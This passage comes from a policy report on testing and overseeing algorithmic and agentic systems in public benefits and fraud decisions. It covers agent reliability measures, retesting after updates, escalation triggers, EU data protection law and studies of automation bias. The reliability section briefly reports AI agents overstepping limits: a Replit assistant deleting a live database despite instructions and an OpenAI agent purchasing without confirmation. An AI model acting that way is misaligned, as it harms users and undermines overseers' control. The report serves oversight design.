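The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception, because it exposed a bias before the model had affected anyone. But the test did not predict the pattern in the pilot, so an agency has to keep measuring for as long as it uses a system.

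Some changes are easy to notice from the number of claims flagged each month. If the invented city's model flags 5,700 claims one month and 9,000 the next, either the applicants have changed or something has gone wrong. The city should also track the share of flags that prove right, and recalculate the group measures each quarter.

Missed fraud is much harder to measure, because nobody investigates the claims that the model passes. Each month it would pass 44,300 claims, about 200 of them fraudulent. If investigators examined a random 500 of these each month, they would probably find only two or three frauds, so the city would need about a year of samples for a useful estimate. The samples would also help the city retrain the model, because the flagged claims don't include the kinds of fraud that the model misses.

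### Testing agents

Smart Check gave each application a single score, but an agent might read the application, look up income records, write to the applicant and change the payment. A mistake at any step can make the result wrong. If the agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of claims without a mistake, assuming errors are independent and the agent corrects none of them. In the invented city, about 9,100 claims a month would contain at least one mistake. To make mistakes in fewer than 1% of claims, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

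A success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly during two years of rising accuracy. It proposes twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

To measure consistency, testers run the same task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, it scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of claims. One always fails on the same tenth, such as claims from self-employed people, and scores 1, so the city can give those claims to staff. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any claim and scores 0.64. It could give two people in identical circumstances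 different results, and the city could not tell in advance which claims would go wrong.

To test robustness, testers make a database time out, reorder its fields or reword the request, then compare the results with those under normal conditions. An agent that completes 90% of claims normally and 72% with the fields reordered scores 0.8 (72/90). Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its record. A predictable agent is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. This is very important if the agency uses that confidence to decide which cases an official should handle.

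Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety from how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. They leave it out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their examples include an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. If an agent makes a comparable mistake once in 10,000 claims, a test of 300 claims has a 97% chance of missing it. In the invented city, the mistake would happen about five times a month.

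More test cases would help, and testers can also create the conditions in which they expect trouble, such as a duplicate record or a payment system that fails halfway through. They need to do this on a copy of the agency's systems, with invented applicants, so that a wrong deletion harms nobody. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to look for broken rules, which makes it practical to check thousands of runs, but an agency would have to check a sample of the model's results by hand.

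Agents are also harder to test alongside officials without affecting real cases. A fraud model can score a claim without affecting the decision. An agent that writes to an applicant needs the reply before it can continue, but in this kind of trial the letter is never sent. Testers can make up a reply, but real applicants sometimes send the wrong document or don't answer. A pilot of an agent will therefore reveal more that earlier tests missed than a pilot of a scoring model, so the agent's first pilot should be smaller.

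### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the version the agency tested. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 19 city employees in the United States, reports that suppliers often add AI features to products a city already owns. It recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI components and new AI features, and to let the city opt out of unwanted features. For an agent, the contract should also cover changes to the underlying model, which can alter the agent's behaviour without adding a visible feature.

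To retest cheaply, the city can keep a fixed set of past claims for which investigators have established the right answer. It should not show these claims to the supplier, who could adjust the system to pass. After each update, testers run the old and new versions on the same claims and look at every case where the results differ. Comparing totals is not enough, because if both versions get 2,940 of 3,000 claims right, the new one may still fail on a different 60 claims, perhaps most of them from one group.

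The committee also needs to retest the system when the city makes changes of its own. An agent that depends on the order of fields in a database can fail when the city reorganises the database, even if the supplier has changed nothing. The set of claims also becomes outdated as rules and forms change, so investigators have to add recent cases. If a new version fails, the city can keep using the old one while the supplier fixes the fault, but only if the contract obliges the supplier to keep the old version available.

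## How cases pass from the system to an official

Even a system that passes its tests makes mistakes, and the tests show roughly how many to expect. The invented city's model flags 5,700 claims a month, of which 4,900 are honest. Whether the honest applicants lose money depends on how the city escalates cases to officials. The city must decide what triggers a transfer, what the official receives, what the official may do, how long the decision may take, what reason the official records, and how the result gets back to the people who maintain the model.

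### One claim, from flag to decision

Suppose the model flags a woman's claim because the address field is blank, but the city keeps her address out of its ordinary records for her safety. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), cites this kind of blank field as something software can misinterpret, along with a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. An official would quickly spot either mistake if the file showed what triggered the flag.

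The file sent to the official needs the application, the facts that raised the score and any earlier letters, because a score of 0.5 means little on its own. People tend to hold on to whatever they see first, and a score shown in red already suggests guilt. The Dutch draft suggests having officials judge some cases before they see the software's result. If an AI agent handled the claim, the file also needs a list of what the agent has already done, such as letters sent and records changed, so that the official can undo it.

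The official then needs the power to correct the record, contact the applicant and keep the payment going. The draft describes a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system. Even with the formal authority to lift a flag, a busy official will tend to confirm it if confirming takes one click and lifting it takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature. The city could ask for an equally short reason for either decision.

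A time limit on the official's decision protects the applicant only if the city also decides what happens when the limit passes. Delay costs the city money if payments continue until the official decides, but if they stop, the applicant goes without the money.

When an official lifts a flag, a reason such as "Address protected, identity confirmed" is useful because the city can give it to the applicant or an auditor, whereas "Reviewed" doesn't explain the decision. Reasons also help the people who maintain the model. If officials lift 60 flags a month because of protected addresses, the maintainers can change how the model treats blank fields. Without that change, the model may flag the same applicant every time she renews her claim.

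Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, studied how Dutch public bodies use software to select people for checks. One body told them it treats every risk profile as temporary and periodically reviews whether the profile is still relevant or needs adjusting.

### What each trigger misses

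An agency can send cases to officials for several reasons, and each leaves some errors undetected.

| Trigger | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Unusual or unclear cases | Errors the system makes with high confidence |
| Fixed rule for grave decisions | Every decision the rule covers, right or wrong | Small losses that add up |
| Applicant's objection | Facts the agency does not have | People who do not object, and errors in the applicant's favour |
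| Random sample | Errors nobody suspected | Nearly all individual cases |
| Alarm about a pattern | Sudden faults that affect many cases | Faults present since launch, and faults in small groups |

A low-confidence trigger, which sends a case to an official when the system reports low confidence in its result, works only as well as the system estimates its own reliability. Suppose a city's system processes 50,000 applications. It reports high confidence on 45,000 and gets 97% of them right, and it reports low confidence on 5,000 and gets 70% right. Officials would receive 1,500 wrong results, but another 1,350 would go out without review. Those 1,350 could easily include errors from a redesigned form, because the system may misread the same field with full confidence every time.

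Fixed rules avoid this problem because they depend on the decision, not the system's confidence. One example is Al Olama's rule that no agent may decide on someone's livelihood. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), requested by the Dutch state secretary for taxation, derives a narrower rule from Dutch administrative law. An agency may make a financial decision without first asking for the person's views only if it can later fully undo the harm of a mistake. The software therefore has to pick out sums payable at short notice that are unexpected, or large relative to the person's income and assets, and that could force the person into steps they cannot reverse. The authority also expects manual review if the agency may hold relevant information that the software cannot take into account.

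A threshold still leaves small losses unreviewed. If the city sent only reductions above €100 a month to an official, a mistaken cut of €40 a month would cost the applicant €480 over a year without triggering a review.

Objections give the city facts it could not have known, but applicants have to raise them. If one in five wrongly flagged applicants objected, 980 would reach an official and 3,920 would not. People are more likely to object usefully if they know why the decision went against them. The Dutch authority consulted on guidance about such explanations in April and May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells says these explanations are meant to help people check the data, ask for a human, give their own view and challenge the decision. Few applicants will report an overpayment they have not noticed, although the city may later reclaim it.

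Random samples also affect how officials see applicants. A Dutch body told Drouen and colleagues that staff who see only offenders come to think that people in general tend to offend, so it adds randomly chosen cases despite the cost. Another body, which uses an algorithm to offer clients extra help, does not show its advisers the score or tell them which clients it picked at random. But random checks reach few of the applicants whose claims were handled wrongly. If the city checks 500 of the 44,300 claims that its model passes each month, each of these applicants has about a 1% chance of being in the sample.

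Alarms about patterns across claims can reveal a fault even when each file looks plausible. The city's model flags about 190 claims a day. If the flags are independent, the daily number would fall between roughly 160 and 220 on 95 days out of 100, so 300 would be a clear warning. A small group is harder to monitor. One that averages four flags a day will have eight or more about one day in 20 by chance, so the city would need several days of figures to recognise a real doubling. The alarm should go to someone who can stop the whole system, because a caseworker can correct only one claim at a time.

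The city should have a fixed rule that no benefit payment stops until an official has decided the case. It should also use random samples and pattern alarms to check the claims that the benefits model passes. Confidence scores are more useful for ordering the files officials read than for excluding files from review.

### Staffing the reviews

Reviewing 5,700 flags a month at 20 minutes each takes 1,900 hours. If each official has 120 hours a month for reviews, after leave, training and meetings, the city needs 16 officials. The earlier estimate of 19 was based on half an hour per flag but counted all of an official's working hours. At half an hour per flag and 120 review hours per official, the city would need 24.

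If the city employs only six officials, they have 720 hours between them, or under eight minutes per flag. That may be enough time to read the application and notice a misplaced comma, but hardly enough to phone the applicant or check a bank statement.

The six reviewers could instead spend 20 minutes on each flag and review 2,160 a month, leaving 3,540 unreviewed. If they took the flags in random order, about 3,040 of the unreviewed claims would be honest and 500 fraudulent. The city would pay the 500 fraudulent claims if payments continued until someone decided, while stopping payments would leave about 3,040 honest applicants without money. After three months, the queue would exceed 10,000 claims.

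Sixteen officials would leave almost no slack. If one were ill for a month, the others would fall 300 flags behind. The 16 would also have no time for cases from the other triggers. Checking 500 random claims at 20 minutes each would take another 167 hours, and reviewing 300 objections at 40 minutes each would take another 200. Including the flags, the work would total about 2,270 hours and require 19 officials.

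A more accurate model would reduce the work. Seven officials could review the 2,270 flags from the model in the committee example. The city could also raise the score needed for a flag, but it would then miss more fraud. If it can afford only six officials, it should set the score so that the model flags no more than about 2,160 claims. With more flags than that, the officials would have to read each claim less carefully.

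### When a human role counts in law

The amount of time officials have also matters legally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This works as a general ban, so nobody has to invoke it. The ban does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that legislation permits with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

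In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated and banks used to decide on loans. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the ruling means that a score has significant effects if a bank almost always follows it, because the score then in practice determines who gets credit. A public body therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an official sign what the software produced.

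How often officials agree with the software is useful evidence of how carefully they review cases, but only if the software's accuracy is also known. In the invented city, only 14% of flags are right, so careful officials would lift about 86% of them. If officials instead confirmed 98%, they would uphold 5,586 flags, at least 4,786 of them against honest applicants. If 98% of the flags were right, the same rate of agreement could result from careful reading.

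#### Before the consequences

The timing of the review is just as important. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens places the human between the computer's choice and its consequences for the person. The city's model stops payments immediately, so an official who looks at the claim a week later comes too late. The city would need specific legislation to allow this. If an official decided before the payment stopped, the city could use the model without such legislation, provided it met the authority's other conditions:

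- It investigates the risk of discrimination beforehand and deals with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- It does not attach other significant consequences to the flag automatically, such as sharing a person's risk label with other bodies.
- It makes the selection sufficiently known to the person, at the latest when it announces the final decision.

An ordinary check is not normally a significant effect in itself, even if the applicant has to send documents and wait longer. An unannounced home visit made solely because software selected someone could be a significant effect, as could a selection that leads to the same person being investigated year after year.

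The official must also know how the selection rule works and check whether its assumption holds for this person. If a tax office selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, the official has to find out whether this homeowner made one. The authority also rejects selection rules whose criteria nobody can properly examine, because a person could not effectively challenge them in court. It gives the weights in a neural network as an example. Read literally, this would prevent a Dutch agency from using a large language model to choose whom to investigate.

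This is one national authority's interpretation. The authority acknowledges that it cannot give a binding and complete definition of terms in EU law, and it had not investigated how the tax office works in practice. But its advice has had consequences. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later asked the Dutch tax administration for a plan and set out the same conditions.

#### What makes an intervention meaningful

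The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on human intervention on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The March draft covers the human, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. Under the draft, officials should have the competence to make the decision and the freedom to consider facts that the software leaves out. If no one person understands both the service and the algorithm, specialists in each can work as a team.

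The draft sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it treats an intervention as less meaningful when the official has less time. Spending under eight minutes on each flag would therefore not automatically be unlawful. The city would have to show that this was enough time for a decision about someone's income, which would be difficult if officials never had time to contact anyone.

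Almost all the bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed took human involvement for granted, but it varied widely. One admitted that its officials get no explanation of what the system did, and that its process falls just short of the authority's interpretation. Some bodies deliberately hide the decision rules from officials so that they judge each file without prejudice.

The city could withhold the system's score at first and still meet the requirement that officials understand the rule. An official would read the claim without the score and record a provisional view. The system would then show why it flagged the claim, and the official would check that reason before deciding. This would make it harder to accept a flag without thinking, although experiments on automation bias better show how often officials do that.

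Some of the Dutch bodies reasonably objected to adding people everywhere. They said that if the rules leave an official no discretion, a person who follows the same steps as the software adds little, and automation may be fairer and less prone to error. One body had responded by giving its staff more discretion where they used to follow a fixed plan.

The evidence about Dutch practice is thin. Drouen and colleagues received 36 complete responses from the 86 organisations they surveyed and held group discussions with eleven, but did not examine the tools in use. Some organisations were still working out which tools they had.

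### Agents and approval at fixed points

Unlike a fraud flag, an agent that takes 20 steps on each claim gives the city no obvious point at which to involve an official. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed one official from each of six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) to find out whether existing oversight could handle such agents.

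In these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cyber security must approve digital projects and can veto them. Project teams consult these units when something changes, such as when a project starts, uses a new kind of data, enters a new stage or gains a feature. Oversight largely ends once a unit has approved the project. Interviewees often described the relationship as adversarial, and some said that teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to the reviewers.

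Schmitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement suits agents badly because they produce relevant events far more often than an ordinary project. Agents can also work across several departments' databases, which makes responsibility harder to establish. In the invented city, an agent that took 20 steps on each of 50,000 applications a month would take a million steps. If one step in 100 needed approval, officials would receive 10,000 requests. At two minutes each, these would occupy three officials full-time, and two minutes is little time to understand a claim. Approving only the project would avoid this workload but leave all million steps unexamined.

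The study proposes moving daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, while a central unit coordinates them and keeps some oversight. It gives three principles for designing the oversight tools. Technical specialists and subject experts should be able to use them separately. Public servants without technical training should help design the screens on which they supervise agents, in the language of their own work. The tools should also allow for old systems and paper processes that an agent can't fully access, and pass cases to a person when automated oversight is not enough.

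A benefits caseworker is more likely than a data protection officer to notice that an agent has misunderstood a tenancy agreement, so the main proposal makes sense. But the interviewees said that staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and very heavy workloads. If the city gave them oversight of agents without reducing their other work, it would repeat the problem of six officials reviewing 5,700 flags.

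The study is also small. Schmitz recruited all six officials through a course he coordinated. They mainly described the oversight of existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are largely extrapolated. The study warns against applying them directly to other countries.

#### When an agent must ask a person

M-25-21 does not list the steps at which an AI agent must stop and refer the case to an official, so US agencies largely decide this themselves. Al Olama's rule on livelihoods gives a clearer limit for the UAE.

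The city could set its own limits according to what an official can still undo. The agent could read files and look up records freely, but would have to ask an official before it stopped a payment, demanded money or sent personal data to another body. It would also have to consult an official when records conflicted or the applicant asked for a person. The payment system should enforce these limits by blocking restricted actions until an official approves them, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction.

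Applicants may use agents too. Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, described using one to pursue a tax refund from the District of Columbia, according to MeriTalk. The agent found that the refund was waiting for a utility bill, uploaded the bill and phoned the District government. She did not yet know whether the refund would arrive. If such agents made objecting almost effortless, far more of the city's wrongly flagged applicants might object. Handling objections from all 4,900, at 40 minutes each, would take 28 officials. Those officials would also have to know whether an agent had permission to act for the applicant. Gleason pointed out that an agent with someone's login can have the same access as that person, even if the person wanted it to do only a few tasks.

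At an industry event in November 2026, she said that agencies should measure whether a service completes real tasks, handles exceptions and recognises when to escalate to a human. Her remarks were not formal guidance, but an agency could measure how well a service escalates by the share of wrong results that reach an official and the share of escalated cases that need correcting. In the low-confidence example, these were 53% (1,500 of 2,850) and 30%. An agency should publish both figures, because it could improve the second by escalating fewer doubtful cases, which would let more mistakes go out without an official seeing them.

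## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Escalating a claim gives an official the chance to correct a mistake, but the official still has to recognise it. Automation bias, or trusting the software too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. An official makes an error of commission by stopping a payment because the model flagged it, although the file shows nothing wrong, and an error of omission by paying a fraudulent claim because the model did not flag it. People can also reject a system's good advice, particularly after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

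### Green's argument

Many governments require human review without evidence that it prevents such errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person deciding, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people usually cannot do the checking these policies require of them.

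A restriction on fully automated decisions changes little where an official already signs each decision, and elsewhere an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token signature. Letting officials override a system helps only if they use that discretion well. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

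Policies that call for meaningful review generally expect the reviewer to understand the system, weigh all the evidence and be able to disagree. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. Agencies also often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is a difficult task.

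Green's second objection is that the promise of review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it must be good enough to justify those changes. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for precision, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion. An agency can thus take credit for the software and still blame the reviewer when the software fails.

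Green would make agencies prove that review works before they use a system. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and some uses would be banned. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software could largely make the decision if it needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. People would decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

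The experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then move to practitioners in a laboratory. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before launch, and the agency would track overrides afterwards. A 2023 policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW on the draft AI Act also recommends testing. It concludes that governments should not rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

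The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the files and staff to run the tests. But the evidence supporting it is weaker for benefits decisions than for criminal justice. An override that looks like a mistake may also reflect something the score was not meant to measure, such as how serious the judge considers the charge.

### Experiments with professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained machine-learning models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones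 left them out.

In 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

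The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which favoured men and Germans. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians despite the warning.

However, even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded more broadly that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but it is less clear how far the results apply to caseworkers, who are not paid according to how applicants perform and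 can usually ask for more evidence.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed it came from an algorithm followed it about as often as those who believed it came from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to experts, but they could still be too willing to follow both.

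The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

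In an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023, *‘Just like I thought’*) found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own intuition. Explaining the advice did not increase their trust in it.

These studies suggest that reviewers are best at catching errors that conflict with what they already believe. Suppose a caseworker in the invented city suspects that self-employed people hide income, and the model has learned the same bias from old files. The caseworker will probably let the model's false flags against self-employed people stand, and a second reviewer from the same office might too.

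### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model trained on past reports, has given them scores from 1 to 20. It estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, a worker must get a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

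After Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, launched a tool to help workers screen child welfare hotline calls, it discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values. Workers had therefore seen some wrong scores without knowing it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The tool had changed those decisions overall, but workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

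Unlike many reviewers, the workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they could form their own view of the risk. The errors were also mostly small, and even a faulty score usually gave a reasonable idea of the risk. The study therefore shows that experienced staff can resist some wrong scores under these conditions, but it cannot show how they would respond to a system that is wrong most of the time.

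Studies of the same hotline report different results on racial disparities because they make different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, and found no significant change in disparities. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), compared the workers' decisions with what the algorithm would have done alone. The workers had reduced the gap in investigation rates between reports about Black and white children from 20% to 9%. So the workers prevented a larger disparity that full automation would have caused, but the tool did not make the hotline fairer than before. The 2022 study's findings on accuracy were more mixed, and a narrower gap does not by itself mean that more decisions were right.

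### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made serious errors when software decided alone, and also when staff took part. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million. Its fraud detection relied mainly on fixed rules that compared claimants' reports with information from employers.

One MiDAS rule spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt later averaged yearly income in Australia. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have claimed while working. MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that former claimants no longer checked. If the person did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without an official looking at the case.

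Claimants accused of wrongly receiving benefits had to repay them with interest and could owe a penalty of four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

In a 2018 IEEE Spectrum article, Robert Charette described the results of the agency's own review. Of 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were false. An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated cases had found an error rate of 93%.

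The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the figures don't establish that staff halved the error rate. If both groups began with 85 false accusations in every 100, staff would have had to clear about 73 of the 85, without dismissing any real fraud, to reach an error rate of 44%. That would be impressive. But if the automated cases were mainly those in which nobody had replied, while staff handled the ones with more evidence, staff might have started with far fewer false accusations and corrected hardly any. Playing "some part" in a case could also mean looking briefly at one step. Even with staff involved, 44% of the accusations were false, so their involvement did not make the process safe.

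Claimants and a union sued in 2015, and that year the agency stopped making fraud findings without staff involvement. The state later refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

### Better models and language models

Staff can become less useful as reviewers when the software is more accurate than MiDAS. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved decisions, while combinations did better in creative tasks.

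People and AI working together tended to perform worse than the better of the two alone when the AI was better than the people, and to outperform it when the AI was not. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI has got it wrong. An agency whose model outperforms its staff could still make better decisions with both than with staff alone, but it might do better still with the model alone.

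Trials with doctors give an idea of how people check language models, which often sound confident when they are wrong. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it had access to better answers but often did not use them.

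Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the opposite problem in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT, and for half of the doctors they put deliberate errors into the advice on some cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors with error-free advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial was small, and a doctor with a real patient could order another test. Still, the result suggests that a training course will not be enough to stop staff in a benefits office from accepting an AI system's errors.

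A language model that summarises a case file may leave out a document, such as a letter from the applicant's landlord. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. An agency can reduce this risk by linking each statement in the summary to the original document, but the caseworker will find the missing letter only by opening the file.

Some use of language models gets no formal review because managers don't know about it. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in the United Kingdom between June and August 2025. Interviewees described council staff secretly putting internal case notes into ChatGPT. One reported more than a thousand monthly ChatGPT users in council traffic. The sample is too small to show how common the practice is, but a rule about reviewing AI decisions cannot work if the agency doesn't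 know where staff use AI.

### The city's flags after review

The invented city's model flags 5,700 claims a month, of which 4,900 are honest and 800 fraudulent. Suppose officials review every flag before payment stops, and clear 60% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones:

| | Honest claims | Fraudulent claims | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 4,900 | 800 | 14% |
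| Cleared by officials | 2,940 | 80 | |
| Still stopped | 1,960 | 720 | 27% |

The review nearly doubles the share of flags that are correct and keeps 2,940 people from wrongly losing their payments. But 1,960 honest applicants still lose theirs, and almost three in four of the people whose payments stop have done nothing wrong. The officials also cannot catch the 200 frauds that the model never flagged.

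Before the city had a model, its caseworkers also wrongly flagged 1,960 honest applicants, and they found 600 frauds. The model and its reviewers together find 120 more frauds for the same number of false accusations. This gain depends on how well the reviewers work. If they cleared only 40% of the false flags, 2,940 honest applicants would lose their payments, 50% more than under the old process.

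The city can't tell from the override rate alone whether this is happening. It has to know which overrides were right. In the table, officials clear 3,020 of the 5,700 flags, or 53%. If they cleared 53% of the flags at random, the override rate would be the same, but about 2,300 honest applicants would lose their payments and only 376 frauds would remain flagged.

An overall clearance rate can also hide unequal treatment. If 900 of the false flags were for self-employed people, and officials cleared 260 of those and 2,680 of the other 4,000, they would still have cleared 60% overall. But a wrongly flagged self-employed applicant would have a 29% chance of getting the flag lifted, compared with 67% for other wrongly flagged applicants.

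The city could test its reviewers, as Green proposes, by giving them the past claims it keeps for retesting the model. If the test included 300 false flags and officials cleared 180 of them, the true rate at which they catch false flags would plausibly be between about 54% and 66%. Other officials would judge the same claims without the model to provide a baseline.

People tend to be more careful when they know someone is testing them, so after launch the city could add a few invented claims to the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which ones. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff examine.

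### The case for less individual review

Some agencies would serve people better by having officials review fewer cases, because officials are inconsistent. If two officials each clear 60% of false flags and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 48% of the honest applicants they both review. Whether someone keeps their income would often depend on which official reviews the file. Software with fixed rules treats identical claims identically, and the agency can correct a faulty rule for everyone at once, which is easier than correcting the habits of 16 officials.

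If the city holds a new applicant's first payment until an official has read the file, review also delays payment to honest applicants whose flags the official then lifts. The city could instead spend the reviewers' wages on staff to help applicants with their forms, answer the phone or correct mistakes quickly.

The argument becomes stronger as the software improves. Suppose a new model still finds 800 frauds but wrongly flags only 16 honest applicants, making 98% of its flags correct. Reviewers with the same habits would clear about ten of the 16 but also let 80 frauds through. Reviewing all 816 flags at 20 minutes each would take them 272 hours a month.

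Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the city considers each kind of mistake. If it considers a wrongly stopped payment as bad as a fraudulent one, these reviewers do more good than harm only when fewer than six in seven flags are right. If it considers a wrongly stopped payment ten times as bad, they do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 98% of flags are right. Including the cost of the reviewers' time, which these figures leave out, would lower both limits.

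The city's present system needs the reviewers because only one in seven of its flags is right. The argument for less review is strongest for decisions in the applicant's favour and for those that follow mechanically from reliable data, such as raising every pension by the same percentage. Green accepts that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. The argument is much weaker when the software takes away someone's income. It depends on somebody noticing and correcting errors in the rules, but MiDAS issued automated fraud findings for almost two years. The law may also require an official to decide, and the Dutch data protection authority reads Article 22 as requiring this for many decisions.

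### What makes reviewers better

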